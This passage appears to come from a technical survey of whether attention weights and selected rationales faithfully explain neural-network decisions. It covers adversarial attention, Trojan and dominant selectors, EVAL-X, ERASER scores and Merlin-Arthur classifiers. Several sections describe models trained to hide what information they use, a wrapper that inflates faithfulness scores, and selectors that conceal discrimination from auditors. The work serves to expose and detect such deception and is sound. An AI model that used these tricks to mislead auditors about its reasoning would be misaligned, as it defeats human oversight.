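In most games, the highest weights fell on the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. In Ms Pacman and Alien, they swept along the paths that the character could take next, and the agent switched paths when a ghost was ahead. Some maps highlighted places that were still empty. In Space Invaders, two spots of high weight moved with the player's ship, one on each side, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires. They argue that a common alternative, which disturbs part of the image and measures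 how the agent's policy changes, cannot reveal decisions that depend on the absence of something.

"Trip wire" is an interpretation, so it matters that they also tested the agent by altering its input. In Seaquest, they pasted a fish into the video at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish wasn't in the game, only in the video, so the agent turned back and fired again. This makes a memorised routine unlikely, but any agent that responds to enemies might do the same, whatever its attention weights.

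In a second test, Mott and colleagues examined the weights more directly. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the agent on four games. Its scores stayed broadly similar, so the agent did not depend on the many positions with tiny weights. However, the value at each grid position mixes information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, so a bright spot on the map marks an area and its recent history rather than an exact object.

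The attention did not make the agent play worse overall. The scores below cover 57 games, on a scale where 100% is human performance. Both comparison agents had a deeper vision network and no attention.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| No attention, feedforward | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| No attention, recurrent | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

Despite its higher median, the attention agent beat the feedforward agent on only 26 games, lost on 26 and tied on five. It scored 546.5% against the feedforward agent's 8.5% on Seaquest, but 12.3% against 5,885.2% on Chopper Command.

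In a more controlled comparison on seven games, Mott and colleagues also trained a version of the agent whose queries never changed. The median score was 541.1% with queries that depended on the agent's state and 274.7% with fixed queries, although the fixed version did better on Seaquest. An agent can thus benefit from deciding at each step what to look for, without ever making a discrete selection.

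### Different weights, same answer

Researchers often present attention weights on text as a heat map, in which the most heavily weighted words appear to be the reasons for the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if such a map is faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different answer. They tested both expectations mainly on recurrent networks that read the text in both directions.

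For the first test, Jain and Wallace measured how sensitive the output was to a tiny change in each word (the word's gradient) and how much it changed when they removed the word. They compared the word rankings from each measure with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across data sets. In a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch, since each of its states can contain information about every word in the text.

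For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", but a map that highlighted "was" gave the same output, a 1% probability that the review was positive. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so the original map is misleading. The main exception was hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and different weights did change the output.

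Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace computed them separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many weightings are bound to give the same result. The existence of other weightings also doesn't make the actual one false. If a mosaic contained two identical car photographs, weight could move from one to the other without changing the output, but the actual weights would still correctly show which photograph the model used.

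They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by giving every position the same weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. On two news tasks, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, which helps explain why shuffling the weights changes little there. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so that task does need attention.

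Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They built a simple model that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from other models. One of those models was an adversary, trained to reproduce the original model's predictions with weights as different as possible from the original's. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores.

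| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly on every task except anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original model's.

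But the adversary could still be accurate. On long film reviews, its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a measure with a maximum of about 0.69, yet it scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. A person inspecting this model would see an accurate answer but unhelpful attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. They maintain that the weights can still offer plausible explanations, and that researchers should check each model and task.

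Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, suggest how a model can be accurate with unusual attention weights. When they changed a trained recurrent model's attention weights to be far from the originals, its accuracy on long film reviews fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a new model to have different attention weights from the start, accuracy stayed at 90%. They infer that training moved the information to other internal vectors, where the new weights could access it.

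Later work narrowed the scope of the adversary tests. Tutek and Šnajder point out in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) that very different weights might be a second valid explanation, which we can't judge without knowing which explanations are plausible for the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different weights. Simple classification may therefore leave the most room for alternative weights.

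### Erasing the most heavily weighted items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained classifiers on product, film and business reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers. They then erased chosen items by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and checked whether the prediction changed. The test is limited because it covers only the vectors that enter the attention layer, and those may already mix information from many words.

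Erasing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, which supports the common reading that higher weights mark more important items. But erasing the top item rarely changed the model's answer. In models that weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, the answer stayed the same at least 84% of the time on every data set.

Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the answer changed. If the weights rank importance well, a few erasures should be enough. For comparison, they also ranked items by how much a small change in each weight changed the output. This gradient ranking often needed fewer erasures to change the answer. In every model with an encoder (the component that mixes information between neighbouring words or sentences), it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as the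 attention ranking did. In some models, the answer typically stayed the same until almost every item had been erased.

Erasing an important item can leave the answer unchanged, because a text can contain the same evidence twice. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sports in which several sentences each reveal the topic. In the mosaic task, suppose two segments show cars, each with a weight of 0.3, and each car adds 10 to the logit at full weight. The logit is 6, half of it from each car, and the probability of "car" is 0.998. Erasing one car and rescaling the remaining weights raises the other car's weight to 0.43, and the probability is still 0.986.

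Mixing by the encoder seems to be part of the reason gradients ranked the items better than attention did, a difference that repeated evidence does not explain. In models without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better, and the answer changed after far fewer erasures. These models were more readable but less accurate, scoring 46.1% instead of 50.3% on film reviews and 58.6% instead of 63.0% on Yelp reviews.

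### Models trained to show misleading weights

The alternative weights in Jain and Wallace's study were hypothetical. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained real models with a penalty on attention to certain words. The models gave those words almost no weight but still relied on them.

For one task, telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, Pruthi and colleagues adjusted the data to make gender a strong clue. A recurrent model got 96.4% right with the gendered words and 93.3% without them. Training with the penalty on attention to those words cut their share of attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the model was evidently still using gender.

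Three graduate students read highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They suspected it had in 66% of cases with ordinary attention, but never with the manipulated weights. They also rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

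Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways the models kept the information. Recurrent models moved it into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. On a task of identifying a person's gender from pronouns, one such model was still over 99% accurate after the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. Models that could not pass information between words enlarged the vectors of the words whose attention was suppressed, which offset their small attention weights. Discrete selection of raw words prevents the model from using either method.

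The manipulation sometimes reduced performance. When attention weights were manipulated to hide a recurrent model's use of film reviews, each paired with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, the model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT, a larger transformer model, lost almost no accuracy under the same manipulation. In English-to-German translation, cutting the share of weight on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 with ordinary attention to 20.6. Equal weights scored 18.5, and no attention scored 14.9.

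These models were trained to mislead, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention weights offer real insight. Their result matters most for audits, where a developer may have a motive to hide what information a model uses and the auditor may not know how the developer trained it.

Jain and Wallace had already suggested a promising alternative, attention that selects a small part of the input. In 2020, Jain and Pinter, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, worked together on FRESH, which guarantees that a prediction depends only on the selected words by discarding the others.

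### Sparser weights

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. It finds the set of non-negative weights, summing to one, that is closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Ordinary gradient descent can still train the network, so sparsemax looks like a way to discard input without reinforcement learning. Martins and Astudillo describe the result as a "more interpretable selection".

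Meister and colleagues tested that claim with recurrent networks and transformers on two sets of film reviews and one of newsgroup posts. Sparsemax made the weights a better guide to which internal vectors mattered. In the recurrent model for long film reviews, the weights' agreement with the gradient ranking of those vectors, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.77 to 0.98. But their agreement with the gradient ranking of the input words fell from 0.36 to 0.31, and in the transformer it fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Across six combinations of model and data set, word-level agreement fell in four, barely changed in one and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 in the other.

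Meister and colleagues also found that many words influenced each internal vector, so giving a vector zero weight does not exclude the word at the same position. They conclude that there is not yet good reason to think sparse attention makes models more interpretable.

The evidence is mixed. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that Treviso and Martins, in *The Explanation Game* (2020), found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions. Gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance. Sparse weights can damage performance, however. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports that a text summarisation model's performance collapsed with sparsemax unless the top layer of the decoder, the part that writes the summary, kept its softmax.

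### Attention heads in current models

Most of these experiments used small networks with a single attention layer. Today's language models are transformers with many layers, each with several attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms with their own weights. An explanation is harder to read from these weights because later layers mix the output of earlier ones.

One example is *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. *Semantic Gravity Wells* cautions that attention weights are a "routing" signal and don't directly indicate what information the model uses. These figures are also averages over heads and layers,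 so they could hide differences in a few important heads.

Researchers can test how much an attention head matters by setting its output to zero and measuring how the model's performance changes. According to Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues found in the same year that heads focused on neighbouring words were among the least important despite their high weights, while heads for rare words had lower weights but were essential.

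These tests have weaknesses too. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both appear unimportant even if the model needs at least one of them. Setting a head's output to zero can also give the rest of the network an input unlike any it received in training, so some researchers replace the output with its average.

Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which should then be tested by intervention. They also report that researchers have reduced toxic outputs by altering selected heads, which suggests that some of these hypotheses are accurate enough to act on. But knowing that a head matters for a task does not tell us which words led to a particular answer. Finding those words still requires changing the input or the attention weights in the individual case, as Mott and colleagues did with their cut-off and Serrano and Smith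 did with their erasures.

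## The case against both: a selection can hide the reason for it

Attention weights show how much of each part of the input went into a blend, and a discrete selection shows which parts the predictor received. Neither shows why the model weighted or picked those parts. The network that computes the weights or the selection from the input is usually no easier to interpret than an ordinary classifier.

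This objection is more serious for discrete selection, because supporters of that method claim more for it. A selector for text usually reads the whole input, so it can work out the answer itself and encode it in the words it passes to the predictor. Masking still guarantees that the predictor sees only those words, but they may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Suppose most training reviews of Zenko, an invented brand, are negative and most reviews of other brands are positive. The model labels the review "The lamp from Zenko has a stiff switch but a good light" negative because of the brand. If the selector kept "Zenko", a person could see that. But the selector could instead keep "The lamp" or "stiff" and get the same label.

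### Trojan explanations: the selection as a code

Suppose the selector keeps the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one. The predictor can then classify the review by counting the words it receives, so it outputs "negative" for "The lamp" whatever those words mean. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a way its reader does not expect. The selector can also encode the class in the position of the words it keeps, or in punctuation, with commas for one class and full stops for another. It can also signal a class by leaving out everything that would support the others.

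The word-counting code comes from Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. They point out that it need not reduce accuracy, because an unrestricted classifier that reads the full text in effect makes the decision. In a better-disguised version, the selector keeps the three most negative words whenever that hidden classifier predicts "negative". A person would find this selection reasonable, but it depends on a black box as much as the word count does.

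The lamp review has 12 words, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible selections, and a selector needs only two of them to encode two labels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that training can favour such codes. The result covers selectors and predictors trained jointly, with a penalty on the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best such pair keeps at most one feature per input. The selector can assign a different position to each label, so the position alone identifies the label, and any further feature would add to the penalty. If the input leaves the label uncertain, the choice of features can encode the label probabilities instead.

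Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with L2X, a method that trains the two parts together, on images of handwritten digits. The selector could keep only one of each image's 784 pixels, and the model still got 96.0% of the digits right. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit, so the selector must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

Text models with ordinary settings show weaker signs of the same problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* describes an experiment in which a new classifier had to predict the original model's decision from only the mask of kept and dropped positions, without any words. The experiment covered Lei and colleagues' model, a 2019 model by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH. Blank cells in the results mark cases where training failed.

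| Score from the mask alone (%) | Short film reviews | News topics | Long film reviews | Electronics reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
| Bastings and colleagues' model | 62.8 | 42.4 | | |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 58.4 |

The masks therefore contain information about the label, but the predictors may not use it. The information could also be there because people complain at greater length than they praise, in which case a selector that picks words only for their relevance will keep more words of a negative review. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* claims only that nothing in these designs prevents the selector from signalling the label to the predictor through its choice of words.

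Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a model that selects only "very" from "very good" and gives the top score of 1. The selection omits "good", which was essential to that score. Camburu also describes a simple way to catch this, which is to feed the selected words back into the whole model and check whether the output stays the same. Given only "very", the model selects nothing and outputs 0. The check would also catch "The lamp", which contains no brand and no opinion, unless the model's default label was negative.

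### Dominant selectors: the decision comes first

Suppose the selector picks the label "negative" because of the brand and then keeps the word "stiff". The selector isn't using a strange code, and most people would accept "stiff" as a reason. But if the lamp came from another brand, the selector would keep "good" and the label would be positive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* calls this a dominant selector.

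The trick works because the predictor learns what a word means from the cases in which it receives that word. Suppose only half of all reviews containing "stiff" are negative, but the selector keeps the word only when the brand suggests a negative review, and 90% of those reviews are negative. The predictor then learns that "stiff" means a 90% chance of a negative label. The word becomes as informative as the brand, even though the predictor never receives the brand.

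Training can reward selections that hide the reason. A developer might train a selector to imitate the words that people highlight as reasons, but people avoid citing some reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* describes a hypothetical review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the country's name causes a negative label but the selector picks "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the label. Camburu's check may miss such a case. With only "stiff" as input, the model has no brand to rely on, so it may well treat the word as a complaint and output "negative" again.

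A dominant selector makes the explanation useless in a dispute. In another invented example, a long review of a book holder praises its strength and complains about its price, but the selector keeps only "nice". A customer can't tell from that word whether sturdiness affected the label. A selection of several good and bad points would look more trustworthy, because people would take it for a summary made before the decision. They might also take a selection for evidence gathered afterwards to support a decision. A model that selects and then predicts doesn't guarantee that the selection is either of these, since the selector may have made a hidden decision first.

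A selection can also leave out an important reason even when training does not reward hiding it. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, without selecting the value itself. The predictor then applies the rule that matches the type of image it receives.

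The test used three artificial data sets, each with 11 features. The eleventh feature determined which of the others mattered, so it was relevant in every case, but three jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time.

The objection is weaker against the glimpse model. Its location network receives only earlier glimpses, so the recorded patches contain anything that influenced a choice of location. The first glimpses might still determine the answer and the later ones might serve no purpose, but the evidence would be in those patches.

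Like a text selector, soft attention can hide why it highlights a word. A network can put its highest weight on "stiff" because it has already processed "Zenko". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* adds that nobody has clearly explained the steps by which a heat map leads to a decision. Select-then-predict models at least have a stated sequence of steps to test.

### Selections that change with a synonym

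Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. Those numbers also condense the input, and similar pictures get similar numbers, but nobody accepts them as an explanation, because the network that produces them is a black box. The comparison goes a little too far, because a rationale, unlike those numbers, is readable and rules out direct use of the other words. It still shows that a readable intermediate step isn't an explanation if nobody understands how the model produced it.

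Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can understand a selector by replacing single words in film reviews with synonyms, such as "writer" with "author". Human judges checked 100 of the replacements and found that in 91, the sentiment stayed the same and the same rationale was still adequate. The experiment used only cases in which the model's label did not change, so one would expect the selection to stay the same too.

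Replacing a word changed the selection in 22.6% of cases for a model of Lei and colleagues' type and in 33.5% for one of Bastings and colleagues' type. In the first model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word, which is fairly easy to understand. In the second, over 70% were at other words, often five or more words away. The second model was also more accurate, at 47.3% against 43.3% on a five-way rating task.

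Graduate students who knew machine learning then looked at ten examples of the models' selections and tried to match selections to sentences before and after one word was replaced. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would get about 40. The study is small, and the task is hard because the two sentences are nearly identical. Some instability may also be harmless, because a review can contain the same evidence twice and either copy is sufficient. But the students had not learned the selectors' rules from the examples, which is how people usually learn how a model behaves.

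### A separately trained evaluator

A code works only if the predictor has learned it. Training a new predictor on the selected features doesn't expose the code, because the new predictor can learn it too. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues propose, instead trains an evaluator on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the input, so the pattern of kept features carries no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn from the features themselves. The tester then gives the evaluator the selections from the model being tested.

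They also used the idea in a training method called REAL-X, in which the predictor learns from random selections while the selector learns to choose features for it. The table gives the results on handwritten digits. INVASE is another existing method that trains the predictor and selector together, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that also trains them together, included for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, separate evaluator |
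|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell to about what guessing among ten digits would give. REAL-X's fell much less, and on the artificial data REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, although it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. About half the images showed the condition, so guessing would score about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

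The evaluator's scores are inexact measures of what a selection reveals. It typically trains on images showing about 392 of their 784 pixels, and almost never on images showing only one. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate models for each subset of features and found similar results, but it may still have scored INVASE too low on the digits. INVASE kept roughly the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could encode little about the label. Its own predictor still scored 93.1% from those pixels, so the evaluator's 50.3% may partly reflect how rarely it trained on such selections.

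EVAL-X would expose the choice of "stiff" in the lamp review, because the evaluator would have learned that the word alone means only a 50% chance of a negative label. But if the review also contained "awful", a dominant selector could keep "awful" instead. The evaluator would then predict the same label, even though the brand had determined it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) presents two simple ways to encode the label that get the best possible scores from EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to detect encoding.

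### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most common tests remove text and measure how the model's confidence changes. Let x be the full text, r the rationale, x∖r the text without the rationale, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives label y when it receives x. The ERASER benchmark, a collection of tasks for comparing rationales, uses two measures:

Sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

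Comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x∖r)

Sufficiency is near zero if the rationale alone is enough for the label, and comprehensiveness is high if the label depends on the rationale. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.) Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full lamp review, 0.85 for "stiff" alone and 0.88 for the review without "stiff". Sufficiency is 0.05, which looks good, but comprehensiveness is only 0.02, which suggests that something else in the review supports the label. Repeated evidence would also lower comprehensiveness, so a low score is a reason to suspect that the selection hides the real reason for the label, but it isn't proof.

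Hsia and colleagues showed how to inflate both scores without changing anything a user would notice. A rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed, looks different from ordinary text, so they trained a detector to distinguish the three and wrapped it around an existing classifier. Ordinary text goes to the classifier as usual. The wrapper sets the probability of the matching label to 1 when it detects a rationale alone, and to 0 when it detects a text without its rationale. On full film reviews, the labels and highlighted words stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose sharply. Integrated gradients and LIME in the table are two other methods of scoring words.

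| How the highlighted words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored higher than any real method did without it. This is possible partly because subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the full-text term and leaves p(y | r) − p(y | x∖r). The combined score therefore depends only on how the model behaves on fragments of the text, which it never receives in normal use.

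An honest developer would not build such a wrapper. But even without one, a low probability on a fragment may mean that the fragment is odd, not that it lacks evidence.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, examined what sufficiency measures. They used four small language models, of 110 to 160 million parameters, and six data sets in which people had marked rationales. If a low sufficiency value means that a rationale is informative, texts with low values should be easier to classify, and training a model to attend to their rationales should help.

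They found no such pattern, and often the opposite. After that training, BERT was right more often on the 10% of texts with the highest values than on the 10% with the lowest. The gap was 62 percentage points on the task where the training had helped most and 15 on the task where it had helped least. For GPT-Neo the gaps were 75 and 38, but for ModernBERT they were 1 and −7. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects how the words outside the rationale affect the prediction, and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

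Part of this pattern follows from the formula. It calculates sufficiency for the correct label, so a model can get a high value only if it gives that label a high probability on the full text, which usually means that it classified the text correctly. The finding is therefore better evidence against treating the values as a scale of informativeness than for any particular new interpretation. It also doesn't cover comprehensiveness or large models.

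Developers still build on both ideas. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026), the work on tissue slides, uses versions of them as conditions a selection must meet.

### Predict, select, then verify

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations* proposes changing the order of the steps so that the predictor labels the full text first. A selector then looks for a rationale that gets the same label when the predictor receives nothing else. Because the label is already set, neither a Trojan code nor a dominant selector could change it. The rationale supports a more modest claim, that its words are sufficient for a decision the model has already made.

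This gives up the main advantage of discrete selection, because the label now depends on the whole text. The verification is also easy to pass. In the lamp review, "stiff" would pass if the predictor treats it as negative, and the brand would remain hidden. Zheng and colleagues object that a rationale should come before the prediction, and that the predictor may behave arbitrarily on fragments. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* reduces the second problem by adding randomly highlighted texts to the training data.

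To make the rationales more useful, the proposal adds a comparison with another label. The user picks a label that the model did not choose and the words that support it. If the model assigns that label to those words alone, a search finds the smallest addition that restores the original decision. For the lamp review, a user could pick "positive" and offer every word except "Zenko". If the model labels this text positive, the smallest addition that makes it negative again is the brand name, "Zenko".

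In one real case, a model misclassified a business article about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. The model classified the article correctly without the headline, but adding back any one of three parts of the headline, "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users", brought the error back. The method works well when the user or an automatic search supplies the right words, but it does not produce a complete list of reasons.

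### An adversary that inspects the discarded text

In 2019, Mo Yu and colleagues proposed adding a second predictor, an adversary, that learns to predict the label from the text the selector discards. Training rewards the selector when the adversary fails, so the method in effect trains for comprehensiveness. If the selector keeps only "stiff", the adversary can use "Zenko" to predict a negative label, so the selector has to keep the brand as well.

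Training against the adversary doesn't limit what else the selection contains. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could keep all the relevant words and still add the first one or two words of the review as a code. The adversary would find nothing useful in the words left out, and the predictor could use only the code. The relevant words would even make the selection look more reasonable.

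*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) constructs a different failure, using an artificial data set of 14 images in two classes. In class A, six images show one fish each, and the seventh shows six fruits. In class B, six images show one fruit each, and the seventh shows the same six fish. Every fish and fruit therefore appears once in each class, so none of them reveals the class by itself. But if the selector sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, the classifier can label 12 of the 14 images correctly. Each of those 12 images contains only one object, so the adversary has nothing else to send.

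### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Wäldchen and colleagues offer a remedy with a mathematical guarantee. It has three components, named after characters in a type of proof from computer science. Merlin selects a part of the input that should lead to the correct label, and Morgana selects a part of the same input that should lead to the wrong one. Arthur, the predictor, receives one of these parts with no indication of which component selected it, and outputs a label or "don't know".

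Morgana makes codes unreliable. Suppose Merlin and Arthur agree that "sea" means a boat and "sky" means an island, although pictures of both kinds contain sea and sky. Morgana can then send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur does better to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes a boat from an island. In the lamp example, Morgana could send "stiff" from a positive review of another brand, so "stiff" would stop working as a sign of a negative review.

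The guarantee concerns precision. Take the part that Merlin selects from a random input, then draw another random input that contains the same part. Precision is the probability that both belong to the same class. It has a lower bound:

Precision ≥ 1 − e₁ − (κ/α)e₂ / (1 − e₁ + (κ/α)e₂/B)

e₁ is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the correct label from Arthur, and e₂ is the share for which Morgana gets the wrong label from him, each taken for the class where it is higher. Anyone can measure both on test data. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. α compares Morgana's success at finding misleading parts with Merlin's success at finding convincing ones. κ measures how unevenly the parts are spread between the classes, and is 6 for the images of fish and fruit.

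With both error rates at 5%, classes of equal size and α = 1, the bound is 0.90 if κ is 1, 0.71 if κ is 6 and 0.11 if κ is 100. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on κ, which Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently measure for realistic data. They conjecture that Merlin would find even a large κ hard to exploit. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, they assumed that κ and α were both around 1, and the resulting bound stayed below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but loose for very small ones, which are the easiest for people to read.

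They also tested whether the method prevents deliberate hiding. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin send one feature, and penalised it for sending the person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on the training, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women. The choice of feature revealed the person's sex, so the discrimination continued but was hidden. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to sending the sex openly. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy then dropped to 45%, and the classifier could no longer discriminate effectively.

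An auditor could apply the same test to a company's hiring model by training a separate Morgana. The result is reliable only if the auditor's Morgana is as capable as the company's Merlin. The theory covers two classes and assumes that each input has one correct label.

Even a sound system doesn't show why Merlin chose one informative part over another. If "awful" appears almost only in negative reviews, Merlin can choose the label because of the brand and then send "awful". This matters less than before, because Arthur would output "negative" whoever picked the word. But in a review with good and bad points, Morgana can usually find something that supports the wrong label. Arthur must then answer "don't know" more often, which makes the method a poor fit for mixed reviews like the one about the lamp.

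A part can also be informative because it is a proxy for something else. Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and relationship from the census data before the hiring test because both correlate strongly with sex. When these two features were left in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex to Arthur.

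## Training discrete choices with reinforcement learning

Most discrete models, including Lei and colleagues' selector and the glimpse model, learn from final answers alone. A model trained this way could reach correct answers through wrong intermediate choices. The record of its choices would then be accurate but would not show a sensible way to solve the task.

### How REINFORCE works

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992. Suppose a policy gives a choice z the probability p(z), and the choice earns a reward R(z). The expected reward is:

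J = Σ p(z) R(z)

Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise J, so it needs the slope of J with respect to those parameters, written ∇J. The reward for a given choice doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ R(z) ∇p(z)

With billions of possible sequences, training has to estimate this sum from random draws. This works only if each term contains its own probability p(z), since that is how often the choice turns up. The slope of a logarithm supplies this. Because ∇log p(z) = ∇p(z) / p(z), one can replace ∇p(z) with p(z) ∇log p(z):

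∇J = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z)

The training algorithm samples a choice z from the model and multiplies the resulting reward by ∇log p(z), the direction that makes z more likely. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

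A single draw can still be far from the average. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such methods, recommends subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward:

∇J = Σ p(z) (R(z) − b) ∇log p(z)

The baseline b does not change the average gradient estimate. On average, it subtracts b Σ p(z) ∇log p(z), which equals b Σ ∇p(z). This term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

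In a simple example, a policy chooses between A, with a reward of 1, and B, with a reward of 0, with equal probability. Its only parameter is the logit of A. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to this logit is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, the gradient sample is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 when the model draws A and 0 when it draws B. These average to the true slope of 0.25, but neither sample equals it. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for B, so every sample equals the true slope.

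A baseline helps more when the rewards are larger. If A earned 101 and B earned 100, the samples without a baseline would be 50.5 and −50, and it would take a huge number of draws to estimate their average of 0.25 accurately.

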